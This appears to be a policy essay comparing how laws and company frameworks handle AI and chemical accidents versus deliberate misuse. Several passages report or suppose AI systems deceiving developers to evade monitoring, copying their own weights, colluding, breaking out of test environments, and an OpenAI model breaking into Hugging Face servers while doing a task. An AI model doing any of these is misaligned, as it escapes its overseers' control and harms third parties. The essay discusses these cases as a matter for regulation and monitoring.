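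The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, criticised the government for explicitly dropping bias. A biased model that turns down good job applicants harms people without anyone intending it, so dropping bias meant dropping one kind of accident. Others suspected that ministers wanted to please Washington, since Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration a few days earlier. The timing is consistent with that motive but does not prove it.

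Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and this was largely true of its work on catastrophic accidents. It continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for research on preventing misalignment, so its use of "security" includes some harm that no human intends. The institute cannot license or ban models, so its renaming is better evidence about political language than about regulation. The US Commerce Department also dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in June 2025, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

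### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

For the sensitive uses, a provider must manage the risks of the system's intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The phrase comes from product safety law and covers any use outside the intended purpose that could be expected from ordinary human behaviour. A doctor who uses a tool on children when its maker tested it only on adults is misusing it in this sense, though she means no harm. This difference in meaning matters when comparing AI laws, because most of the debate about AI misuse concerns people who intend harm.

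The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act's preamble lists both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control among the risks that deserve attention.

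A Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. It is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, from accidents as well as attacks;
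- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, such as helping unskilled people carry out serious attacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

The company puts all four risks through the same process. It works out how each harm could occur, tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and adds safeguards if it is not. The Code lists both a model's capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do) as sources of risk. Capabilities matter for both accidents and misuse, but propensities matter most for accidents, because in misuse the user supplies the harmful intent and the model only has to comply.

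The Act defines a serious incident mostly by its outcome, much as Seveso does. The incident or malfunction must lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" seems to allow for harm that a malicious user causes with the system. It is less clear whether a murder counts if the killer asked a chatbot an ordinary question and got an accurate answer.

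The Code's deadlines depend on the kind of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other cases. The five-day deadline covers the loss of a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. It applies whether a thief copies the weights or the model sends a copy of itself elsewhere. In either case, the company files the same report with the European Commission's AI Office.

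### California and New York

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators then turned from liability towards transparency. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

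SB 53 mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: (1) giving someone expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or (3) evading the control of its developer or user.

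When an AI model helps someone make a weapon, it is nearly always being misused, and a model that evades control is misaligned. Acting without oversight could be either, because a thief might tell an agent to steal from a bank or the agent might do so without being told. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not separate misuse from misalignment, and it sets the same damage threshold for all three behaviors.

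Two kinds of event seem to fall outside the definition in an American law on catastrophic AI risk. Suppose a hospital lets a model set drug doses and the model makes an error that kills sixty patients. The model has not given anyone a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and a plain error would not count as murder or assault because those usually require a guilty state of mind. This is the closest AI equivalent of a worn valve, and the EU's definition of a serious incident would cover it. Suppose instead that a skilled hacker directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid. A human is overseeing the model's conduct, and malicious software is not one of the four kinds of weapon in the definition. Other laws apply to both events, including medical liability and computer crime law.

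A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to the model's weights, changes them or copies them without permission, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

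The developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The 15-day reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes and has no particular reason to prioritize accidents over attacks.

Requiring an injury before an incident must be reported suits an accident regime better than a security one. If a foreign intelligence service copies a model's weights, nobody is injured at the time, so the theft alone would not have to be reported as a critical safety incident. The EU's rules on explosives precursors, by contrast, require a business to report a significant theft of the chemicals within 24 hours, whether or not anyone has built a bomb.

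New York's RAISE Act originally used different terms from California's law and set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, and they amended it in 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) treats the two states' definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident as largely the same. New York has a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours, and reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

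### Three bills in Congress

No comparable federal law exists. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft in June 2026 and introduced its core as a bill, the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks later, on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July text shows in detail how a drafter can combine accidents and misuse in one bill.

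The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk with some changes. It added cyber weapons to the types of weapon covered, which brings in the hacker who directs a model step by step. It also counted only assistance that is "not publicly available". Accident law has no such exception, so an operator cannot excuse a chlorine leak by showing that a neighboring plant also has chlorine. The exception makes sense for misuse, because a model adds little danger if it repeats what a library already offers.

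The bill also changed which incidents developers must report. The June draft had not required actual harm, Future of Privacy Forum noted, but it left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill put deception back on the list. It also required developers to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if no one was hurt, so the regulator would learn of near misses of both kinds.

A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. The report would include the date, the reason the incident is critical and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer would not have to state whether anyone meant harm, though the regulator could ask for more information. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, even if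 the only cause was a badly trained model.

All this would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The same test applies to weapons and to loss of control, although the probability of a deliberate attack is especially hard to estimate. The bill allows some specialisation, since the Under Secretary could form expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on the verifiers' licences.

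After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add a provision on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By December the act had two rivals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revision is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

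Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had argued for legislation partly because developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents", which is an argument about accidents. He also co-sponsors a bill that deals only with security, announced in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). It would let AI companies and researchers share information about threats such as distillation attacks, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He can evidently support a licensing system that covers accidents and misuse together and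 a separate security law without contradiction, because the bills deal with different parts of the problem.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Jacobs complains in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would have to meet federal standards, and CAISI could require them to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months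 to start.

Its liability rule separates accidents from misuse more clearly than anything else in the three bills. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a model broke into a company's servers while trying to finish a task, the company could presumably claim against the developer. If a fraudster used the same model to rob the company, and the model did just what he asked, the rule as Hashim and colleagues describe it would not obviously apply. A court might then have to decide whose intention matters, and what the developer and the user had asked for.

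### What AI law joins and what it leaves apart

The table covers the five questions for each law or bill. For the FRONTIER Act, it combines the July text with what is known about the revision.

| Law or bill | List | Analysis | Safeguards | Publication | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models above $10^{25}$ operations | Developer assesses four named risks | Developer reduces risks and secures the model | Summaries where needed, without sensitive details | AI Office |
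| California, SB 53 | Models above $10^{26}$ operations | Developer, under its own framework | What the framework promises | Framework and model reports, with redactions | Office of Emergency Services for reports; attorney general for penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's | Close to California's | Department of Financial Services |
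| FRONTIER Act | Models above $10^{26}$ operations | Developer and outside verifiers | Developer's framework; power to block models | Redacted reports; regulator gets the full text | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Outside verifiers | Approval before release | Sponsor wants monitors to ensure transparency | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal standards, emergency orders, liability | More transparency from developers | Commerce Department |

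Unlike chemical law, AI law uses the same list and the same regulator for accidents and misuse. CFATS did not cover loose fertiliser, but SB 53 has no comparable gap. Once a model is above the threshold, the law covers both weapons risks and loss of control, and the developer reports on both to the same office.

However, the joint threshold is cruder than a chemical one. A tonne of chlorine has known properties, whereas $10^{26}$ operations measures the computation used to train a model and is only a rough guide to its hazardous capabilities. A small model trained on biological data might be dangerous if misused, yet fall far below the threshold. Chemical regulators can set different thresholds for theft and release of the same substance, but drafters of AI laws do not yet know enough to do the same.

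The laws group accidents and misuse together in risk analysis mostly because they specify so little about how to do it. California requires a developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and then to follow that description. A company could use one method for terrorists and another for misaligned models, or the same method for both. Stricter rules would not settle that choice immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law depend on methods that do not exist yet.

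The publication rules also treat accidents and misuse together. Under the July FRONTIER text, a company could remove passages to protect its risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it would have to justify each removal and send the regulator an uncut copy. This resembles the 1999 US restrictions on chemical plants' worst-case estimates.

AI law still separates accidents from misuse in some ways. In the EU, sellers of explosives precursors must check their customers and report suspicious ones, but SB 53 places no such duty on a company that sells access to a model. Criminal law deals with the fraudster or hacker afterwards, under statutes that mostly contain no provisions on AI developers. The misuse rules in frontier AI laws therefore concern the model and its developer, and much less the customer.

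These laws are closer to what the first section calls a single regime than to a shared core. SB 53 has one register and one reporting channel, but it also imposes a common duty to write a framework and follow it. The companies set any separate duties for accidents and misuse.

### Separate thresholds in the companies' frameworks

The laws mostly build on documents that AI companies were already writing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulation through published safety frameworks. These frameworks typically define a level of capability at which a model becomes too dangerous to use with ordinary precautions, and set out what the company will do when a model reaches it. The capability level is similar to a Seveso threshold, except that the company chooses it.

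The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework makes the clearest division. Its misuse thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, concern help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its misalignment levels concern "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to understand its own situation and get around human oversight. A model reaches the lower misalignment level when it is aware and stealthy enough that the company cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. The company calls the misalignment section exploratory, and one safeguard it proposes is an automated monitor that checks the model's reasoning for signs of deception.

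A third group of thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, doesn't fit neatly into either category. Google DeepMind notes that someone could misuse such a model and that the model might act in ways nobody directed. Members of Congress have also proposed a separate bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, it would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors.

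OpenAI separates misuse from accidents when it sets safeguards, after it has assessed what a model can do. Its Preparedness Framework (April 2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The thresholds depend on hazardous capabilities, regardless of intent. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it can give someone with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The framework then describes separate safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model. For malicious users, OpenAI considers whether the model refuses dangerous requests, whether its monitors catch the rest, and whether it can ban the people responsible. For a misaligned model, it considers whether the model lacks the ability to do harm by itself, whether it reliably follows instructions, and whether people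 would notice and stop it if it did not.

The framework addresses security controls separately. Securing a model's weights protects them from foreign spies and may also stop the model from copying itself elsewhere, so the same work can count towards both kinds of protection.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, sets thresholds for models that help people make chemical and biological weapons, with a lower threshold for known types and a higher one for new types. It also sets thresholds for sabotage by models that have extensive access to sensitive systems and some capacity to act independently and covertly, and for models that can automate research. Anthropic covers all of these in the same periodic risk reports, but the arguments differ. For weapons, it has to show that determined users would struggle to get the model's help, while for sabotage it has to show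 that the model itself is unlikely to attempt it or to succeed.

All three companies therefore use one document and one internal process for both accidents and misuse, and separate the two when they choose safeguards or set thresholds. How they divide them is partly a matter of convenience. For instance, Google DeepMind lists hacking ability under misuse, although hacking can also happen without a malicious user, as it did when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face.

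## The case for separate regimes

Chris Jahn (2025) of the American Chemistry Council, a trade association for chemical manufacturers, argues in *America Can't Afford Chemical Security Gaps* that safety and security both matter but "require different solutions". OSHA and EPA did not design their rules to stop someone determined to turn chemicals into weapons, so Jahn wants Congress to restore CFATS alongside them. The Alliance for Chemical Distribution also wants CFATS restored. Its president, Eric Byer, told reporters in January 2024 that businesses do not normally ask for regulation, according to the trade news service 3E.

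Byer has a point, although CFATS was comfortable for the companies it regulated. A spokesman for the American Chemistry Council called its flexibility one of its strengths. The associations were also comparing CFATS with no security programme, so their support is little evidence of whether they would prefer it to a well-designed joint regime.

Lin and colleagues offer the clearest version of the argument for AI. They distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent, and argue that each needs its own "toolbox" of methods and its own rules. Safety rules would emphasise testing before release, while security rules would set cybersecurity standards and require companies to respond to incidents. But they do not ask for two agencies, and they recommend a unified framework for managing both kinds of risk.

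### An attacker adapts and a faulty valve does not

A worked version of the checksum example from Lin and colleagues shows why accidents and deliberate misuse call for different tools. Suppose Alice sends Bob the message "pay 250" with a checksum, simplified here to the sum of the digits, 7. If noise on the line turns 250 into 850, the digits add up to 13, and Bob knows something went wrong. But if Eve intercepts the message and changes it to "pay 950", she can add up the digits herself and replace the 7 with 14, and Bob notices nothing. Real checksums use better formulas, but those are public too.

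To stop Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code. She computes the code, $S = \mathrm{MAC}(m, k)$, from the message $m$ and a secret key $k$ that only she and Bob know. Eve can still change the message, but without the key she cannot produce the code for her new version.

The same difference affects estimates of risk. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that the department often multiplied three numbers:

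$$R = T \times V \times C$$

In this formula, $T$ is the probability of an attack or disaster, $V$ is the probability that it gets past the defences, and $C$ is the damage it would do. The formula can work for floods, because a higher river wall does not change the rainfall. It fails for an intelligent attacker, who looks for weak points, because strengthening one target changes the probability of an attack there and elsewhere.

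Suppose a thief has a 10 per cent chance of raiding one of two fertiliser depots in a given year, and a successful raid on either would do 100 units of damage. He would succeed 80 per cent of the time at the first and 40 per cent at the second, so he chooses the first, and the risk is 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8. The first depot then builds a fence that cuts his chance of success there to 20 per cent. He now chooses the second depot, so the risk falls only to 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4. Applying the formula to the first depot with $T$ unchanged would give 2, because it would leave out his switch to the second. By contrast, replacing a worn valve at the first depot would not make the valves at the second more likely to fail.

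The National Research Council concluded that no single number could meaningfully combine the risks of terrorism and natural disasters. It recommended estimating them separately and comparing the results. The council was considering floods and hurricanes rather than chemical leaks, but most leaks, like floods, are not deliberate.

The argument applies quite directly to AI. An accident regulator testing a frontier model that writes and runs software for customers would give it thousands of ordinary tasks, including some impossible ones, and count how often it did something nobody had asked for, such as breaking into another company's server to finish the job. A misuse regulator would hire people to trick the same model into writing malware or explaining how to make a nerve agent, and let them keep changing their approach. The accident regulator could learn a lot from a random sample of tasks,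 but the misuse regulator would learn much less from a random sample of prompts, because an attacker needs only one that works.

However, one office can use two methods. Even the National Research Council was more optimistic about joint analysis for deciding which protective measures to buy, since one measure may reduce several risks. The communications example is also less clear-cut than it seems, because a message authentication code detects random noise as well as forgery. And some AI accidents may need security methods, because a misaligned model, unlike a faulty valve, might hide its behaviour from a monitor. Attackers' ability to adapt is therefore a strong reason for separate analysis but a weak one for separate agencies.

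### Different skills and clearances

Preventing accidents takes knowledge of things like corrosion and relief valves, while preventing attacks takes knowledge of terrorist groups, and the same official may not have both. The two tasks also differ legally. CFATS required high-risk sites to check whether their staff and unescorted visitors had terrorist ties. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, explains that companies could not do this alone, because they have no access to the government's terrorist watchlist. Homeland Security did it for them, and was vetting about 500,000 people when the programme ended.

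The National Research Council gives some support to the argument about skills. When it considered a proposal to make the Secretary of Homeland Security the country's chief risk officer, it objected that the job would need expertise ranging from engineering to law and the social sciences. It thought an attempt to gather all that expertise in one department would probably fail.

But agencies can share access to a watchlist without sharing anything else. CFATS let sites accept a credential that the Transportation Security Administration issues to transport workers after its own checks, instead of sending their names to CISA. An accident agency could presumably make a similar arrangement. Some of the most useful knowledge is about the site rather than the threat. One company told GAO about an illegal campfire that had spread to its perimeter fence. Its contact at CISA, a security agency, quickly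 brought together the police, the fire service and the railway company that owned the land next door.

With AI, a misuse regulator would need people cleared to know which steps in making a weapon are hardest, so they could judge whether a model's help matters. An accident regulator would need researchers who could examine how training had shaped the model's behaviour. Both would need engineers who could test frontier models, and two separate agencies would probably compete for them. The need for clearance supports a separate unit for secret work, but that unit could be part of a joint agency.

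### Different measures of success

Accident regulators can often count the harm they are trying to prevent. The US Coast Guard measured its work on marine safety by a five-year average of deaths and injuries, as the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar notes in *Running Aground* (2007). Security regulators have a harder time measuring success, since a year without attacks may mean that the defences worked or that nobody tried.

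The vetting under CFATS shows how hard it is to tell whether security rules are worth their cost. Homeland Security told GAO that it had identified 13 people on the watchlist among the roughly 500,000 it checked, or about one in 38,000. That rate is low, but the vetting cost about $500,000 a year for around eight years, and $4 million may be a bargain if even one of the 13 was planning an attack. Nobody knows whether any of them was, or how many people never applied for a job because of the checks. 3E reported that a CISA official cited a study that found a 60 per cent increase in security at chemical facilities, but that figure measures precautions, not the attacks they prevented.

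A government that judged both programmes by the harm they had visibly prevented would probably undervalue the security one. In AI, the accident regulator might track how many unauthorised actions a model takes per thousand tasks, while the misuse regulator might track how long a skilled attacker needs to get dangerous help from it. A change to the model can improve one figure and worsen the other, which a combined score could hide. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may make it surprise honest users less often but also make it more useful to criminals.

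One agency could publish both figures, so the argument requires only separate measures. It becomes an argument for separate agencies if politicians and the public judge the head of a joint agency by one figure and ignore the other.

### The dramatic threat may crowd out the common one

The best-documented American examples are the Coast Guard and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which both joined the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. The Coast Guard works to prevent shipping accidents and oil spills as well as guarding ports. Cuéllar reports that its boats, cutters and aircraft spent 43 per cent fewer hours on marine safety after September 2001, and 64 per cent fewer on protecting the marine environment. Before the move, the Coast Guard had issued about one economically significant safety or environmental rule a year. It issued none in its first four years in the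 department, and its representatives blamed counterterrorism work for delaying one set of oil-spill rules.

These are large effects, but the merger did not cause all of them. The hours fell before the Coast Guard had finished moving. It already combined safety and security work, and after the attacks the government gave it more security duties without enough money for them. The figures are therefore better evidence of what happens inside a body with two missions than of what happens when two bodies merge.

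Some accident work also held steady. GAO's *Coast Guard*, testimony from 2003, found that search and rescue stayed at about the same level while fisheries enforcement and drug interdiction fell sharply. Drug interdiction, which targets deliberate wrongdoing rather than accidents, was cut again later. Military Times' *Coast Guard hurt drug interdiction by focusing on migrants GAO says* (2026) reports that between 2021 and 2023 the Coast Guard cut the hours it spent on drugs by 62 per cent and increased those it spent on intercepting migrants by 66 per cent, partly because it considered the migrant work life-saving. Urgent work seems to displace less urgent work, whether the harm it addresses is accidental or deliberate.

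*Using Organizations* (Perrow, 2005) describes how FEMA turned towards nuclear war and domestic unrest under President Reagan. The agency developed an advanced communications network for a nuclear emergency, but kept it so secret that its own disaster staff could not use it. They bought walkie-talkies from Radio Shack when Hurricane Andrew approached in 1992. FEMA was an independent agency throughout, so its neglect of disasters did not depend on being part of a security department.

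The emphasis on terrorism returned after 2001. By 2005, Perrow writes, three of every four federal preparedness grants went to counterterrorism. That year, GAO found that 12 of the 15 emergencies in Homeland Security's planning scenarios were terrorist attacks, and the local officials it interviewed complained that the grants focused too heavily on terrorism. Fortune (2020) cites a GAO figure of more than $1 billion in FEMA grants for counterterrorism in 2019, compared with $315 million for natural disasters.

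This may have caused FEMA's failures after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Perrow thinks the agency had deteriorated, but he wrote within weeks of the storm and also considers it possible that Katrina would have overwhelmed any agency. Roberts reached a much more positive conclusion a year before the storm in *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (2004). FEMA's political leaders had begun planning to make counterterrorism a priority but then reversed course. He credits the agency's reputation for handling natural disasters, which gave it the influence to protect its mission. Katrina makes his conclusion look optimistic, but the two accounts are compatible, since an agency can keep its official mission while losing money and experienced staff.

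Not all of the money diverted to preparing for terrorism was wasted. GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities Homeland Security wanted emergency services to have were useful for both attacks and other disasters. The needs for the two differed most in prevention, which is the main purpose of the chemical and AI rules.

Another explanation is that politicians wanted some of the cuts. Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* that presidents have also used reorganisations to gain control over work unrelated to the stated purpose. If the White House wanted less marine regulation, a separate agency might have lost its budget anyway. Separation does not protect security work from cuts either. GAO reports that CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 in 2024 to 52 a year later, although by then CFATS had lapsed.

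Even so, this is the best argument for separate agencies, because a separate budget makes it harder to move an accident inspector to counterterrorism without anyone noticing. Cuéllar himself preferred a milder remedy. He wanted Congress to create an office for safety and the environment inside Homeland Security, staffed mainly by career officials. He also wanted closer monitoring of rules the department failed to issue. Congress could also reserve part of a joint agency's budget for accidents.

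A single AI regulator would face similar pressure. If terrorists used a model to help build a weapon, ministers would want every available tester working on misuse, and there might be nobody left to check whether the next model disobeys its users. A serious loss of control could instead draw testers away from misuse. Separate regulators would not stop dramatic harms from drawing attention away from ordinary ones in the same category. An accident regulator might spend its whole budget on models that escape their developers' control and ignore those that give patients the wrong dose, and a misuse regulator might neglect fraud because it was worried about nerve agents.

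### A narrow law is easier to pass

Congress renewed CFATS four times, Byer says. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it again, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) urged the Senate to agree. Few members wanted to oppose a programme with "anti-terrorism" in its name, and the bill did not require them to decide how much chlorine a factory should hold. A narrow law can also be easier to enforce. CFATS inspectors, for instance, did not have to judge whether a site's reactor was well designed.

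But the Senate never voted on the House bill. 3E identifies the obstacle as Senator Rand Paul, who argued that CFATS was inefficient, redundant and a burden on small companies. Byer replied that 98 per cent of his association's members were small businesses, and he told 3E in a later interview that one senator had held up the bill for unrelated reasons. Paul's complaint about redundancy is a fair objection to separate regimes in general, since a company may have to describe the same tanks to several offices. The lapse is weaker evidence against them, because CFATS ended on an expiry date set by Congress, and Congress could have set one for a joint programme too.

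For AI, a narrow misuse law might require developers to check customers who want advanced help with biology and to protect their models' weights. The misuse regulator would then examine customer records and security, while an accident regulator enforced another short law on testing and loss of control. Each bill would give opponents less to object to than a joint bill. However, California and New York have already passed laws that cover both dangers, so a joint law is possible, at least when it mainly requires transparency. Two narrow laws can also leave a gap between them, as several laws did at the fertiliser depot in West, Texas.

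Separate laws do not require separate regulators, since the EPA had duties under both an accident law for chemical plants and a security law for water systems.

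## The case for one regime or a shared core

If the ammonium nitrate at the Texas depot catches fire, the volunteer crew needs to know how much is in the bin and how far a blast would reach. It makes no difference to them, or to the families next door, whether bad wiring or an arsonist started the fire. People who want to regulate accidents and misuse together usually begin by arguing that the same people get hurt either way, so the law should protect them against both.

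Supporters of joint regulation disagree about how much to combine. A full merger would put accidents and misuse under one set of duties, including a single analysis of what could go wrong. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) comes close to endorsing the single analysis. It treats a threat as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can often incorporate a threat model, a security analyst's account of who might attack a system and how. It argues that threat models aim to protect a system from the outside world, whereas the main worry with AI is the harm a system does to the outside world. Leveson's example of the open valve supports the same conclusion, because either a broken sensor or an intruder could have misled the operator.

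A shared core is more modest, since it joins only the register and the reporting channel.

### Germany's accident ordinance

Germany implements Seveso through its Major Accidents Ordinance, which requires operators to take the precautions needed to prevent major accidents. Under section 3(2), they must consider sources of danger in the plant itself, sources in its surroundings, such as earthquakes and floods, and interference by unauthorised persons (Umweltbundesamt, *12. BImSchV*). Operators can leave out a cause only if they can reasonably rule it out.

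An earlier version of the ordinance, also published by the Umweltbundesamt, already had the third item before the attacks of September 2001, but it had little effect in practice. Hermann and Neuser (2004) explain in *Sicherung von Industrieanlagen gegen Eingriffe Unbefugter* that until 2001 people thought a terrorist attack on a plant so unlikely that regulators could not expect operators to design for it. After September 2001, operators could no longer exclude such attacks so easily. Germany could therefore apply its accident law to terrorism without a new clause, while the EPA worried about whether an attack could count as "accidental".

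In October 2002 a commission advising the German government on major accidents adopted a guideline on what the third item required. *Sicherungsmaßnahmen zum Schutz von Betriebsbereichen vor Eingriffen Unbefugter* (2005), a study for Bavaria's environment agency, sets out the steps. An "unauthorised person" is anyone who deliberately acts to cause damage, even an employee with a valid pass. The operator first asks whether any part of the site could cause serious danger. If so, it asks whether it can reasonably exclude a deliberate attack from outside, given the current threat, the location, how much depends on the plant staying in operation, and whether the company is a symbolic target.

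If the operator cannot exclude an attack, it has to secure the site. Nobody should be able to cross the boundary without force, tools or deception, and staff should notice an intruder within a reasonable time. Under the guideline, it should also be impossible to set off a major accident without inside knowledge or technical equipment. This last requirement applies to the plant's design as much as to its fences. A tank that a trespasser could empty by turning one handle would not meet it, and a worker might turn the same handle by mistake.

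The guideline KAS-51 replaced the old one in November 2019. It also covers blackmail, drones and cyberattacks, according to *Maßnahmen gegen Eingriffe Unbefugter* (2019), a summary by the German standards body DIN.

Inspectors check all this during ordinary accident inspections. In North Rhine-Westphalia, a group of state authorities wrote an optional list of questions for them, Bezirksregierung Köln's *Fragenkatalog „Eingriffe Unbefugter“* (2023). An inspector who uses it judges whether the operator's threat analysis is plausible, checks whether the hazard analysis in the safety report considers intruders, and asks about break-ins, thefts and cyber incidents since the last visit. The list combines questions familiar to safety engineers, such as which equipment a falling drone could damage, with security questions, such as how guards plan their patrols, which ideally follow no fixed timetable.

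### One report with two analyses

Cyberattacks show why even a joint regime may need two analyses. Gebhard and Richter (2021), in *Darstellung der IT-Sicherheit im Sicherheitsbericht und in den Genehmigungsunterlagen zur Anlagensicherheit*, advise operators in North Rhine-Westphalia on how to cover IT security in a safety report. Their example is a safety controller with an open USB port. Someone who plugs in a laptop could change the limit at which the controller shuts the process down and cause a major accident.

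A normal hazard analysis assumes that one safety-relevant part fails. The analyst might ask what happens if the cooling pump stops, and find that a temperature alarm shuts the reactor down in time. But a hacker who gets into the control system can stop the pump and silence the alarm together. A plant with 20 safety functions has 20 possible single failures but $2^{20} - 1$, or more than a million, possible combinations of one or more failures, which is too many for an analyst to work through by hand.

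Gebhard and Richter therefore recommend assessing IT risks separately, but documenting the methods and results in the same safety report. The IT assessment starts from the safety functions identified in the hazard analysis and leads to measures that make a successful attack on those functions sufficiently unlikely. Analysts can then keep assuming one fault at a time in the hazard analysis.

Germany regulates some other matters separately. According to DIN's summary, separate laws, including the one on explosives, protect certain substances from unauthorised access. The ordinance is poorly suited to preventing theft, because stealing a few sacks of a substance causes no major accident at the site. Background checks on staff fall under a separate security screening law, which the government extended in August 2003 to sites with upper-tier duties under Seveso. According to an English summary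 of Hermann and Neuser's research from the Umweltbundesamt, the procedure is to identify the sensitive parts of a site and the people who work there, then screen those people.

The evidence on results is weak. The Bavarian study looked at about 30 sites, too few for useful statistics, and it excluded terrorism. It recorded which security measures sites had but did not test whether they would stop anyone. The safety reports that officials had examined usually described security only in general terms, for example that the works had a fence or that visitors had to register. This suggests that operators can satisfy a joint duty on paper with a sentence or two, though the study predates KAS-51 and the newer inspection questions. Germany's experience is good evidence that accident inspectors can ask about intruders, but it gives little support to the claim that this prevents more harm than a separate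 security programme would.

### Pathogens and nuclear plants

The United States has something close to a shared core for dangerous pathogens. Its Select Agent Program covers microbes and toxins such as anthrax bacteria, the Ebola virus and ricin. The program grew out of a law Congress passed in 1996, after a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail under false pretences. Congress extended the program in 2002, after the anthrax letters. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run it together, and a laboratory registers with one of them.

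Under that one registration, the laboratory must write a biosafety plan to protect staff and the public from infection, and a separate security plan to keep the agents away from unauthorized people. One "responsible official" at the laboratory is accountable for both. The laboratory uses the same form to report a theft, a loss or an accidental release. Specialist work is still divided between different bodies. For example, the FBI vets people who want access to the agents but does not assess the laboratory's ventilation.

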